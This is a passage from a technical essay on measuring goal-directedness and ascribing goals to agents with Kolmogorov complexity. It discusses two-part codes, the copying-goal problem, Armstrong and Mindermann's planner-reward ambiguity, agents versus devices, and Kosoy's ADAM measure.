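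Another reader objected that satisfying a preference may involve hardly any compression. If describing a world's state takes 100 bits and an agent likes a random three quarters of the possible states, then moving the world into a state it likes shortens the description by only 0.42 bits, to 99.58. Wentworth accepted this figure and saw it as a virtue of the account, since a preference that most states satisfy is easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 0.42 bits.

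Wentworth's argument derives a code from a given utility function, whereas in goal ascription we are given a policy and have to find the utility function. The equivalence holds for every utility function, so we can't use it to choose one. For example, a constant utility function gives all states codewords of the same length, so every policy minimises the expected length.

Choosing the goal whose code gives the shortest description of what the agent brings about would not work either. The construction doesn't count the bits needed to state the utility function, so the shortest description would come from a code that assigned probability 1 to whatever happened, which would take 0 bits. Even for a fixed set of preferences, the length depends on the arbitrary number α. Raising α from 1 to 10 for the thermostat cuts the average description length under its best policy from 1.05 bits to about 0.5,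 without changing its preferences or behaviour.

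## Does the shortest code rule out the goal of doing exactly what the agent does?

The forager's copying goal took 22 bits, twice as many as "food unless a predator is near", but that result depended on the language in which the observer wrote the goals. If the observer keeps the uniform baseline but writes goals in a universal programming language, one that can express any computation, the copying goal always comes within a fixed number of bits of the shortest description, however long the observer watches.

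### Why the copying goal ties

The argument assumes that the agent can meet only finitely many situations, and that the observer and the reader share a program that simulates the environment, so both can compute the expected utility of any policy. The programs measured by K(U), for a goal, and K(π), for the agent's policy, can call this simulation, and its length isn't counted in theirs.

No goal gives a description of π much shorter than K(π). To decode a description, the reader runs the program for U, computes the expected utility of every policy, ranks the policies and selects the one specified by the second part. A program of some fixed length, c₁ bits, can carry out these steps. Placing it in front of the description gives a program that prints π. Since K(π) is the length of the shortest program that does so, the description must have at least K(π) − c₁ bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi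 give the same argument for their two-part code, whose total length for a string x can't be more than a constant below K(x).

The copying goal nearly reaches this limit. The observer takes the shortest program for π and adds a few instructions, which take c₂ bits. These compare the agent's actions with the program's output and return 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. If we treat policies that differ only in situations that never arise as the same, only the agent's policy scores 1. The second part is therefore empty, and the total length is at most K(π) + c₂.

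So a real goal can beat the copying goal by at most c₁ + c₂ bits. This margin depends on the programming language, and watching the agent through another million situations does not raise it. There is no such limit in the other direction, and a real goal can lose to the copying goal by any number of bits. (Because Kosoy's formula omits the bits for the agent's score, a finely graded goal can gain a few bits more under it.)

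### Why it lost in the forager's table

The forager's goal language could express the copying goal only by listing all 20 turns. Suppose we add the phrase "do what the best agent for goal G would do" to the language, at a length of 3 bits plus the length of G. The observer can now state the copying goal as "do what the best agent for 'food unless a predator is near' would do". This takes 14 bits instead of 22 and still picks out only the forager's policy. The real goal is now 3 bits shorter than the copying goal instead of 11, so its weight in Kosoy's formula falls from 2,048 times the copying goal's weight to 8 times.

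The difference between the two languages grows with the record. If a forager follows the same rule in 1,000 situations, the copying goal takes 1,002 bits in the small language, which has to list the turns, but still takes 14 in the larger one, which has the new phrase. In the larger language, the copying goal stays only 3 bits longer than the real goal, however many situations are added.

An observer may have good reasons to use a small language, for example to consider only goals that people would recognise as goals. But the choice of vocabulary then excludes the copying goal, and Occam's razor plays little part. The research proposal *theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on lta*, which builds on Kosoy's work, argues that Kolmogorov complexity gives no proper local ordering of hypotheses and looks for a more informative measure of simplicity. Under Kolmogorov complexity,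 for example, the order of "food" and "do what the best food-seeker would do" depends on a few bits of programming convention.

### Separating the pattern from the noise

Statisticians who use Kolmogorov complexity face the same problem with strings. The set that contains only the string x is always a nearly optimal model of x, because describing the set takes about K(x) bits and no more bits are needed to pick out x. But this model doesn't separate the patterns in x from the noise.

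Kolmogorov's structure function shows where the pattern ends. For each number of bits α, it gives the size, in bits, of the smallest set that contains x and that a program of at most α bits can list:

h(α) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

A larger budget for the model allows a smaller set, so h falls as α rises. However, h never falls more than a constant below the line K(x) − α, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the sufficiency line. On this line, the two parts together are as short as the shortest program for x. The simplest model on the line is the minimal sufficient statistic. Its length is the amount of meaningful information in x, and the bits in the second part are noise.

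The earlier string of 1,000 bits with 100 scattered ones illustrates this. Stating the number of ones takes about 10 bits, and the index takes 464. The observer could also move the first half of the string into the model. If that half has 50 ones, this adds about 234 bits to the model and removes about 234 from the index. The total stays at 474 even if the whole string moves into the model. If the ones have no further pattern, the count is the minimal sufficient statistic, and the larger models only add noise.

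Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, at each level of complexity, the set that gives the shortest two-part code for a string x also fits x best, meaning that x is as typical a member of it as of any set that simple. This holds for every individual string, up to terms logarithmic in its length. The result justifies minimising the code length as far as the sufficiency line. Beyond that point, neither length nor fit distinguishes the models, so the theory also needs a rule to choose the simplest.

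One of their examples is a picture of rain. A sender with little capacity can transmit that it is raining and let the receiver place the drops at random. The same procedure works for the forager with two wrong turns. A receiver who knows only the goal "food" and the score could pick at random one of the 211 policies that score at least as well. The resulting forager would find food about as reliably as the original but would usually go wrong in different places. A receiver who had the copying goal would reproduce the same two wrong turns.

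Mistakes therefore help distinguish a real goal from the copying goal. The next table compares two foragers that meet 1,000 situations, one that never errs and one that makes 100 wrong turns with no pattern. The goal language now also has a 3-bit phrase for copying the policy at a given position in the ranking for a goal. The second part includes the correction for the score, about 8 bits for "food" and 1 bit for the all-or-nothing copying goal.

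| Forager | Goal | Bits for the goal | Bits for the policy, given the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong turns | Food | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| No wrong turns | Copying | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 wrong turns | Food | 5 | 473 | 478 |
| 100 wrong turns | Copying | 481 | 1 | 482 |

The total code lengths are close for both foragers, as the theorem requires. For the one that errs, the copying goal must include every wrong turn, so it is 476 bits longer than "food". An observer who picks the simplest goal whose total is close to the shortest will choose "food" in any sensible language. For the flawless forager, the two goals differ by only 3 bits, and a slightly different language could reverse their order. The same is true of any very simple policy, such as always turning left, because the behaviour contains no noise to assign to one part of the code or the other.

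A drawback of the rule is that someone has to choose a tolerance, which is how many bits longer than the shortest description an acceptable one can be. In the original forager's table, the shortest description had 11 bits. With a tolerance of 1 bit, the observer would choose "food unless a predator is near". With 2 bits, the observer would choose "food", and with 10 bits, the constant goal, which is the simplest of all. The tolerance also has to cover the margin c₁ + c₂, which could be hundreds of bits in a practical programming language. So the rule can work only for agents whose behaviour takes far more bits than that to describe.

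Two results from algorithmic information theory limit what the rule can do even then. No program can find the minimal sufficient statistic of every string. And for some strings, the total code length reaches K(x) only when the model is nearly as complex as the string. An agent whose policy is such a string would have no near-shortest goal much simpler than the copying goal.

It is also unclear what counts as a goal. If the agent passes through all its situations in one course of events, a utility function can assign 1 to any set of policies and 0 to the rest. "Turn left in the first ten situations" is then as much a goal as "food". The minimal sufficient statistic captures the pattern in a policy, but in a universal language that pattern need not be anything the agent is trying to achieve.

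### Copying a brain

Real agents often make mistakes that follow a pattern, and the copying goal can then have the shortest code. Suppose a 10,000-bit program controls a robot that makes a million two-way choices and turns away from food in 2 per cent of them. Under the goal "food", picking out the robot's policy takes about 141,000 bits, because under the uniform baseline regular mistakes take as many bits to encode as random ones. The copying goal can include the controlling program and takes little more than 10,000 bits. "Food" is not among the goals with near-shortest codes, so the preference for simpler goals among them cannot select it.

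A reader raised the human version of this case in a comment on *PreDCA*, a blog post summarising Kosoy's proposal of that name. The post defines the agent's intelligence g by comparison with a random policy but does not say how to draw that policy. The reader assumed that all sequences of actions were equally likely. The formula would then seem to yield the goal of acting exactly like a copy of the reader's brain once the number of actions exceeded the number of bits needed to specify that brain.

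This is correct up to the usual additive constant. If the person's brain takes B bits to specify and the person chooses among N actions n times, the goal of doing exactly what that person does saves about n log₂ N − B bits. If the description of the brain is the shortest program for the behaviour, no other goal can save much more.

A reply to the comment went further and argued that the assumption about the size of the brain is unnecessary. According to the reply, if the copying goal is built up one action at a time, each new action adds one symbol to the program for U. This raises K(U) by 1, which by itself halves the weight. But only one in N random policies takes that action, so the probability p falls by a factor of N, which multiplies the weight by N. Each action would therefore multiply the weight by N/2, and the weight would grow without limit whenever N is more than 2.

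The reply's arithmetic mixes two units. K(U) is measured in bits, and naming one of N actions takes about log₂ N bits. With N = 8, each action takes 3 bits, which divides the weight by 8, while the fall in p multiplies it by 8. Listing actions therefore leaves the weight unchanged, as with the forager's 22-bit copying goal. The reply's method would instead multiply the weight by 4 for each action, or by about a million after ten actions.

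The weight does grow without limit, for the reason given in the original comment. A program for the brain has a fixed length and yields any number of actions. After the first B bits' worth of behaviour, each further action saves another log₂ N bits without making the program longer. So the assumption is needed after all. This growth is relative to having no goal, and a real goal that the agent served perfectly would gain weight at the same rate.

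A table is very good at being exactly the table it is, and the post relies on the penalty for complex utility functions to exclude this copying goal too. The penalty does exclude a goal that spells out the table's complete physical state. But a table's policy is to do nothing in every situation, and "do nothing" is a short goal. If an object in the table's place could act or not act in each of 1,000 situations, only one of the 2^1,000 possible policies would never act. The goal of doing nothing would therefore save nearly 1,000 bits, and the formula would rate the table as highly intelligent.

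The remedy proposed in the discussion was a baseline that gives simple policies more probability, as Kosoy's Solomonoff prior does. A policy π then has a baseline probability of about 2^(−K(π)), so encoding it takes about K(π) bits. The copying goal saves those bits by picking out π alone, but stating the goal also takes about K(π) bits. The net saving is therefore roughly zero for a table, a brain or anything else.

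According to the reply, simpler goals should keep their savings under this baseline, because the only policies that serve such a goal better than the agent are too complex to have much probability. This is wrong if only program length counts. The best policy for any goal U can be computed by a program that combines the program for U with a planner that searches through all the policies. This program's length is about K(U) plus a constant, so the baseline gives the policy a probability of at least about 2^(−K(U)), up to a constant factor. The policy belongs to the high-scoring set, so p is at least as large as this probability, and g is at most K(U) plus a constant. The saving, g − K(U), is therefore at most a constant for every goal.

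The simplicity-weighted baseline stops observers from attributing goals to tables, but it also removes almost all the evidence for real goals. A full remedy has to assign the best policy a high complexity even when its goal is simple, for example by counting the planner's computing time or by giving the agent beliefs that no program can compute.

### When the planner is unknown too

The same tie appears in a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. In the two-part code, the reader uses one fixed planner for all goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer the planner as well, because people fall short of their goals in systematic ways that an observer doesn't know in advance. Their observer knows a person's policy π completely and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Every reward function is compatible with π,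 since some planner turns it into π. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether choosing the simplest pair would solve this problem.

The following three pairs of a planner and a reward fit any policy π. In the first, the reward is always 0 and the planner produces π regardless of the reward. In the second, the reward is the copying goal and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the reward is the negative of the copying goal and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward.

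A short proof shows that these three pairs are among the simplest that fit π. Applying the planner in the simplest pair to its reward gives π, and any of the three pairs can then be built from π. Both steps take only a few instructions in a reasonable language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one where the steps together add at most c bits, for some small c. Each of the three pairs is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. By a similar argument, reversing the sign of any reward and changing the planner to match gives a pair of about the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something and pursues it fairly well from one who wants the opposite and pursues it very badly.

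A fixed planner removes this last problem. Nearly every policy avoids food at least as well as the original forager does, so the goal of avoiding food would barely shorten the code. But using a fixed planner assumes that agents tend to do well by their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that behaviour alone cannot supply them. The assumption also does not rule out the goal of doing exactly what the agent does, because every agent achieves that goal perfectly.

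They also conjecture, for several reasons, that the pair people would consider right is much longer than the simplest. Human biases contain a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next. And people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

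A critic replied that Occam's razor may be sufficient after all, because the right pair could be the shortest way to generate the policy. The three contrived pairs have to contain some program for π. If the shortest such program consists of the person's real planner and real reward, then the contrived pairs contain these too and are slightly longer. The complexity of human biases does not count against this possibility, since the policy is also complex. The critic added that the argument against Occam's razor, if sound, would also undermine physics, because one can describe the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, or by a law that does nothing and "initial conditions" that consist of the whole history.

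The defence was that the two cases differ, because physicists want to predict events and could do so with unlimited data, whereas even complete knowledge of a person's policy doesn't show which part of it is preference and which part is error. The right pair also determines how far each decision falls short of the best one available, so it must contain enough information to produce this record of bias as well as the policy. In the contrived pairs, the record is trivial. The right pair is therefore longer, unless some short program can derive the record from the policy, and nobody has found one. The critic replied that this argument assumes the point in dispute.

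A standard identity, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi use for other purposes, makes the disagreement more precise. Up to a constant,

K(p, R) − K(π) = K(p, R | π*)

where π* is the shortest program for π, and the right-hand side is the number of bits needed to specify the pair to someone who already has π*. The critic's hypothesis says that this number is close to zero. The failure of philosophers and economists is weak evidence against it, because they have worked from observed behaviour, and no one has the shortest program for a human being. The variation in people's judgements is better evidence. If many different pairs seem right to different people, at most a few of them can be close to the minimum, and choosing any particular one of the others takes extra bits.

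Even if the critic is right, the real pair is shorter than a contrived one only by the few instructions needed to turn it into that contrived pair. An observer could use about two bits to exclude the three contrived pairs by name, but others would take their place, such as one with a reward for copying the person in every situation except one. The paper's defender pointed out that an observer who kept excluding them would end up specifying the right pair by hand.

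## What changes when the work of planning is counted?

A goal is a short description of behaviour only for a reader who can plan. "Win at chess" takes a few words, but the reader has to work out how to win in order to recover a champion's moves from them. This work has not been counted so far, because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. That is why a planner of fixed length could turn any goal into its best policy, and why describing behaviour by a real goal was almost no shorter than a baseline that favours simple policies. Kosoy has proposed two ways around the problem. One penalises computation, and the other gives the agent beliefs that no program can compute.

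### Short goals and long tables

Rohin Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One uses minimax. It looks ahead through every possible continuation, assumes the opponent will also play as well as possible, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each move in a table. An observer watching them play would see no difference. But if the winning conditions changed, the minimax program would still win, and the table would be useless.

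The descriptions of the two programs also grow at different rates. Suppose a maze has 10,000 squares with four possible moves on each. A table that lists a move for every square takes 20,000 bits, and doubling the maze's sides raises this to 80,000. The goal "reach the exit" stays the same length. As a reward function, it gives 1 for the exit and the same small penalty for every other square, so its program only has to recognise the exit. A reward function with an unrelated value for every square would grow with the maze, just as the table does. This suggests that a policy is goal-directed if a short reward function and a general method of planning or learning produce it in mazes of any size.

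A short description isn't enough, though. The rule "always take action A" is very short, but an agent that follows it does nothing to make sure it can keep taking action A when something gets in its way.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses AlphaGo, a go-playing program, to contrast mechanical descriptions with descriptions of goals. AlphaGo contains a neural network that chooses strong moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but its goal can be described briefly as "it wants to win at the game of go". The paper treats a thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

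The phrase about go doesn't determine AlphaGo's moves, since stronger players have the same goal. It places AlphaGo in a small set of high-scoring policies, but only for a reader who can tell which policies play go well. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that exhaustive search solves chess and go given unlimited computing power, but nobody can carry out that search in practice. The long list of numbers contains the results of work that the short phrase leaves to the reader.

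### Putting a price on computing

Kosoy's first measure of goal-directed intelligence takes this work into account. It represents a policy as a machine with a finite memory. A program writes out a circuit, and the circuit then takes in each observation, updates the memory and chooses an action. For a trained neural network, the program corresponds to the training procedure and the circuit to the finished network. The complexity of the policy, C(π), depends on five quantities:

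- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for the computing time of the finished policy
- the memory that the circuit needs
- the time that the program takes to write out the circuit
- the memory that the program needs while doing so

C is a weighted sum of these quantities. Program length has a weight of 1, so C is in bits. The two times enter as logarithms, so searching for something adds about as much to C as writing it into the program. For example, a program that tries every possible 30-bit password runs for up to 2^30 steps (about a billion). The base-2 logarithm of this is 30, which is also the number of bits needed to write the password into the program.

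Running time adds little compared with program length, because only its logarithm is counted. For example, a chess player's network might take a billion bytes to write out, while the program that trained it takes only 50,000 bytes. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is then at most 50,000 bytes, since Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. If the training lasts a year at 10^15 steps per second, it takes about 3 × 10^22 steps. If each doubling of the running time adds 1 bit, the training adds about 75 bits, which is less than 10 bytes.

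Kosoy uses C to set a standard for the whole high-scoring set. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ, representing the agent's beliefs about its environment, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by the standard of U and ζ satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Doing as well as the agent must take at least g more bits than stating its goal and beliefs. For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, g is close to the number of bits the two-part code saves over a baseline that gives each policy a weight of 2^(−C).

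The middle term, D(ζ₀‖ζ), is a penalty on the agent's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the agent's prior ζ departs from a reference prior ζ₀, which gives an environment a probability proportional to 2^(−C). The penalty is infinite if the agent rules out something that has a positive probability under ζ₀. Without this term, an observer could encode the policy in the beliefs instead of the goal. For example, the forager's 20 turns are rational for an animal that wants food and is convinced that any other turn leads to a terrible outcome. But this conviction specifies all 20 turns, so it is as complex as the policy.

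A reader objected that the definition still seemed to let everything in, since every policy has a copying goal that is only a few instructions longer. Kosoy answered that C(U) is then about equal to C(π), so g is close to zero, and that a high g requires the policy to be much more complex than the goal. The reader replied that you can always recover the policy from its copying goal, so the policy can never be much more complex. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the copying goal, but said other reward functions may be far simpler than the policies that pursue them. The definition therefore accepts a goal only if using it makes the policy much shorter to describe, which the copying goal doesn't do.

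### The saving is at most the cost of planning

This defence works only if the best policy for a simple goal can be expensive, and its cost has an upper limit. Suppose again that the observer and the reader share a simulation of the environment, and that only program length and running time have a price, with 1 bit for each doubling of the time. The term for beliefs then drops out, and a limit on g follows in three steps:

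1. A planner can compute the best policy for U by evaluating U many times. If it makes n evaluations that each take t steps, the running time is n × t, and its logarithm is log₂ n + log₂ t. The second part is already included in C(U), so the best policy costs at most C(U) + log₂ n plus the length of the planner's program.
2. The best policy does at least as well as the agent's, so by the definition it must cost at least C(U) + g.
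3. Therefore, g is at most log₂ n plus the length of the planner's program.

The planner's program has the same length for every goal, so the part to examine is the running-time term, log₂ n. For the forager, a planner that tried all 2^20 policies would need 20 bits for this term. But the forager's situations are independent, so a planner can choose the better turn in each one separately, which takes about 20 steps, or log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Under the uniform baseline, the goal "food" saved 15 bits for a forager that never made a mistake. When running time is counted, g is at most 4.3 bits plus the length of the planner's program.

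Planning can take more work when the choices in a task affect one another. Suppose the forager must visit 20 patches of food by the shortest route. There are 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. A well-known shortcut finds the best routes through larger and larger groups of patches, keeping only the shortest route to each possible last patch in each group. This takes about 20² × 2^20 steps, or 420 million. The next table compares the tasks, counting the evaluation of one policy as one step.

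| Task | Bits to write out the best policy | Bits of running time to try every policy | Bits of running time with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate turns | 20 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 separate turns | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shortest route round 20 patches | 61 | 61 | 28.6 |

Counting computing time substantially changes the ranking of agents. Under the uniform baseline, a perfect forager with 1,000 separate turns saved 995 bits and looked far more purposeful than one that found the best route round 20 patches. With computing time included, the forager with 1,000 turns has the lowest limit relative to the size of its task, because finding food on one side or the other is easy however often the animal does it.

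Mistakes also matter less. The forager that turned away from food twice has the same 4.3-bit limit as a perfect one, because the best policy does at least as well as both. Its mistakes lower g only if a policy that takes less work does as well as it does. If the food is on the left in 11 of the 20 situations, a forager that turns towards it 11 times does no better than "always turn left", and its g is close to zero.

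The measure is less useful for choosing between goals. In the two-part code, "food unless a predator is near" beat "food" by 1.7 bits because it explained the two wrong turns. Planning for either goal takes about 20 steps, so the limit on g is 4.3 bits for both. This kind of measure shows how hard it is to do what the agent does, and a goal doesn't score higher for explaining the agent's exact choices.

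The best policy for some tasks can be described briefly without mentioning a goal. A shopkeeper who wants to maximise profit may do best by reordering whenever stock falls below a certain level. If there are 1,000 possible levels, stating the right one takes 10 bits. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, studies problems with this kind of regularity, where the difficulty of reconstructing a policy by querying it depends on the boundaries where the best action changes, not on the number of situations. An excellent shopkeeper would get a low g, because a rule of thumb does equally well.

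The logarithm keeps the numbers modest even for very hard tasks. If there are about 10^120 possible games of chess, searching through all of them counts as 399 bits. Giving time more weight would raise this figure, but Kosoy says that increasing such weights can lower g only by a constant. An agent that counts as highly intelligent when computing has little weight would then still do so when it has more.

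These limits depend on the best known planning method. If someone discovers a faster way to find the shortest route, the limit for that task falls, although the forager has not changed. The definition itself refers to the program that needs the least work, whether or not anyone has found it. To show that an agent's g is high, an observer would have to prove that no program does as well with little work, and computer scientists can rarely prove such things.

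The definition also counts the time it takes to find good actions when it measures a policy, but only the time it takes to evaluate an outcome when it measures a goal. If the reader's planning were counted, recovering the best policy from the goal would take C(U) plus the work of planning, which would cancel the saving. So g measures how much work the reader is spared by having a planner whose work isn't counted, rather than how much shorter the goal makes a description for an ordinary computer.

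### When free planning makes everything look like an agent

Orseau and colleagues ran into the same imbalance when describing agents as devices. They compare how probable a system's behaviour is if the system is an agent with some goal and how probable it is if the system is a "device", which simply maps inputs to outputs. If a device's probability depends only on the length of its program, describing an agent as a device never takes much more length than describing it as an agent, because the device's program can contain the goal and a fixed planner, which they call an interpreter.

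Orseau and colleagues suggest the speed prior as a remedy, which gives a device less probability the longer it takes to compute. A device that contains a slow planner then becomes unlikely, so the interpreter no longer makes the two descriptions nearly equal. But their model doesn't count the time an agent spends planning. The agent uses the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of each action from its immediate reward and the value of the situations it leads to. If every device can also be represented as an agent, the penalty for running time may make everything look like an agent.

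Suppose a device has a 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps. The running time adds 20 bits, for a total of 120. An observer can turn this program into a copying goal with, say, 3 extra bits. Since the observer counts only the length of a goal, the agent description takes 103 bits. This is shorter than the 120-bit device description, so the device looks like an agent only because it is slow.

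They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, so that a utility function u of length ℓ(u) has a prior weight of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). The copying goal now counts as 206 bits, so the device description is preferred. In this example, the copying goal could be preferred only if the device ran for more than 2^106 steps. A real goal of 50 bits now counts as 100, which is still less than the device description's 120.

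The doubling also excludes some real goals. A goal that takes 65 bits to state might give a description 55 bits shorter than the device description when those bits are counted once, but 10 bits longer when they are counted twice. The argument gives no reason to choose 2 in particular, and Orseau and colleagues offer it only as an example. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* writes the weight as 2^(−λℓ(u)) and does not fix the constant λ. The experiments in *Agents and Devices* used four simple goals, so they did not test the correction.

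Kosoy's measure doesn't need this correction, because C(U) includes the running time of the utility function. A copying goal that contains a slow program is itself slow. In the example, it would take 123 bits, compared with 120 for the policy.

### An agent that no program can match

Kosoy at first thought the definition had to include computing time, but later found that it didn't. The argument against large savings assumed that some program could compute the expected utility of every policy. This assumption fails for an agent with a Solomonoff prior over environments, because no program can compute that prior exactly. So there may be no program that finds the best policy for even a very simple goal under these beliefs.

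This gives an unbounded version of the measure, with Kolmogorov complexity in place of C. A policy has intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ, every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

where ζ₀ is now the Solomonoff prior. If no computable policy does as well as the agent, then g is infinite and Kosoy calls the agent perfectly goal-directed.

The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with a Solomonoff prior over environments, updates it from its observations and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It cannot be built because its prior is uncomputable.

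In 2023, Kosoy put forward another version in her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, under the name Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. The formula is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

Here M is a universal programming language, and it determines the agent's beliefs, because the Solomonoff prior depends on the language in which the programs are written. The minimum covers every policy π′ whose expected utility under those beliefs is at least as high as that of π. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies both the goal and the language. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since g may approach a value without reaching it.)

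An observer calculating g would go through every possible combination of a goal and beliefs. For each one, the observer would find the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent's and subtract the bits needed to state the goal and the beliefs. The largest difference is g. Kosoy lists four properties of this measure:

1. AIXI has an infinite g, because no computable policy does as well as AIXI by AIXI's own standard.
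2. A computable policy has a g no higher than about its own complexity, K(π). The reason is that the policy does at least as well as itself, so the minimum can't be greater than K(π). Kosoy suggests thinking of g as how many of the bits needed to describe a policy contribute to its agency.
3. Some computable policies have a g as high as one likes and roughly equal to their full complexity.
4. Changing the language that measures the lengths changes g by no more than a constant.

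The second property gives a low g to a rock or a thermostat with a stuck relay because their policies are very simple. Policies that consist of random actions are extremely complex, but they also get a low g because a simple policy could match them on any simple goal.

The fourth property is an advantage over an earlier measure by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this score depends entirely on the choice of language. In some languages, the prior gives so much weight to environments where any unusual action leads to an inescapable hell that AIXI takes the same action forever, yet still gets the highest possible score on this measure. Under ADAM, "always take the same action" has a g of at most a few bits, whatever the agent's reasons for doing so.

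This case also shows that the first property needs a qualification. An AIXI that always takes the same action follows a computable policy, so the second property limits its g. AIXI has an infinite g only if its goal and prior make its best policy uncomputable. A simple enough goal may also leave that policy computable. For example, if the prior strongly favours a world in which action 1 produces observation 1, and the agent wants an unbroken run of observation 1, then its best policy is to repeat action 1.

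### Three versions that may or may not agree

ADAM is closely related to the saving from the two-part code. One of the variants that Kosoy considers is

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ log₂(1/p) − K(U, M) ]

where p is the probability that a policy drawn from a Solomonoff prior over policies does at least as well as π. This is exactly the largest saving that any goal achieves against a simplicity-weighted baseline, except that the observer also pays for the agent's beliefs.

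ADAM uses the complexity K of the simplest policy in the high-scoring set instead of the probability p of the whole set. The simplest policy contributes about 2^(−K) to p, so log₂(1/p) can't be more than a constant above K. But p can be much larger than 2^(−K) if many policies contribute to it. If the set contained 1,000 policies of 30 bits each, K would be 30, but log₂(1/p) would be only about 20. So g is at least as large as g′, up to a constant, and may be larger.

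The third version, g″, replaces the maximum with an average:

g″(π) = log₂ of the average of 1/p over U and M

The average uses a Solomonoff prior over goals and languages, so it gives each pair a weight of about 2^(−K(U, M)). In terms of Kosoy's formula for inferring goals, g″ is the logarithm of the candidates' total weight, and g′ is the logarithm of the largest single weight. The difference between them depends on the best candidate's share of the total. If that share were 77 per cent, as in the forager's table, g″ would be larger than g′ by about 0.4 bits.

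Kosoy has shown that g and g″ are each at least as large as g′, up to a constant. Whether all three are equal up to a constant is an open problem. She slightly prefers g because she can prove the third property only for that version. For g′, she knows that computable policies can have arbitrarily high values, but not that these values come close to the policies' full complexity.

Kosoy conjectures that random processes don't produce agency by luck. If a computable procedure turns coin tosses into policies, the average g of those policies should be no higher than the complexity of the procedure, up to a constant. The variant g′ is convenient here because the same bound follows for it from the earlier result that a policy drawn from the baseline has at most a 2^(−s) chance of saving s bits under any goal. A procedure of complexity k contributes at least about 2^(−k) of the Solomonoff prior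 over policies, so the chance that it produces a policy with a g′ of at least s is at most about 2^(k−s), and the average g′ can't be far above k. This argument doesn't settle the conjecture for g, which may be larger than g′.

### A code that no computer can read

According to the earlier argument against the simplicity-weighted baseline, no goal could save more than a constant, but by ADAM's third property, g can be arbitrarily high. These results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about the reader. In the earlier argument, a computer could recover the policy from the description, so the policy was itself a short program. With ADAM, the description still gives a goal and beliefs that determine which policies score well, but to find those policies the reader would have to compute expected utilities under a Solomonoff prior, which no computer can do.

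A reader could decode the description with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. But if policies could use the oracle too, the best policy would again be a short program and the saving would shrink to a constant. The saving in ADAM comes from giving the reader of the goal a power that the policies lack, as it did in Kosoy's first measure, where that power was computing time that isn't counted.

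An exchange about simple machines shows how this protects the measure. A policy with n internal states takes on the order of n log n bits to write out. With 100 states, two possible observations and two actions, the table has 200 entries of about 7.6 bits each, or roughly 1,530 bits. This length limits the policy's g, but Kosoy doesn't know whether any such policies come close to the limit. A reader suggested that the limit could be much lower, because a short program could try all the machines up to a given size and imitate the one that performed best, so it would do at least as well as any of them. Kosoy replied that no program can measure how well the machines perform, because their performance depends on the Solomonoff prior.

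A more damaging objection is that ADAM would give a low score to an agent with immense powers of planning. An agent can approximate AIXI by searching for a very long but limited time, and its program needs only a general search method, the goal and a number that sets the limit. That number can be enormous and still have a very short description. The Ackermann function, for example, grows so fast that A(4, 2) is 2^65536 − 3, which has 19,729 digits. An agent that searched for that many steps would presumably pursue its goal extremely well, but its program would be only slightly longer than the goal and the search method combined. The objector estimates that g is at most about 2c + log₂ k, where c is the length of the search method and k is the number given to the Ackermann function as both its inputs.

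The estimate isn't a proof, because it assumes that an agent searching for the best way to serve one goal achieves that goal at least as well as an equally powerful agent pursuing another. Kosoy nevertheless accepted the point and said it was why she regarded ADAM without limits on computing as only a toy model. Counting running time removes the problem. A search of A(4, 2) steps adds little more to Kolmogorov complexity than the few bits needed to name the number, but it adds about 65,536 bits to C.

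Kosoy expects a more realistic ADAM to use a measure like C, or preferably one based on a "frugal universal prior", a planned replacement for the Solomonoff prior that would account for limits on computing. No such version seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* restated Kosoy's formula unchanged and noted that it is hard to compute because the maximum covers every utility function and every universal language. The paper's own measure replaces the complexity of a goal with the number of situations or moves that carry a reward, which is easy to count.

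## How have researchers coded an agent's mistakes, and what did their tests find?

Few agents serve a goal perfectly, so the second part of the code has to record the agent's mistakes. In Kosoy's formula, the observer does this by picking out the agent's policy from all those that do at least as well. Most researchers who tried goal ascription on actual behaviour instead gave each action a probability, high if the action serves the goal and low if it doesn't, and used these probabilities to determine the code lengths.

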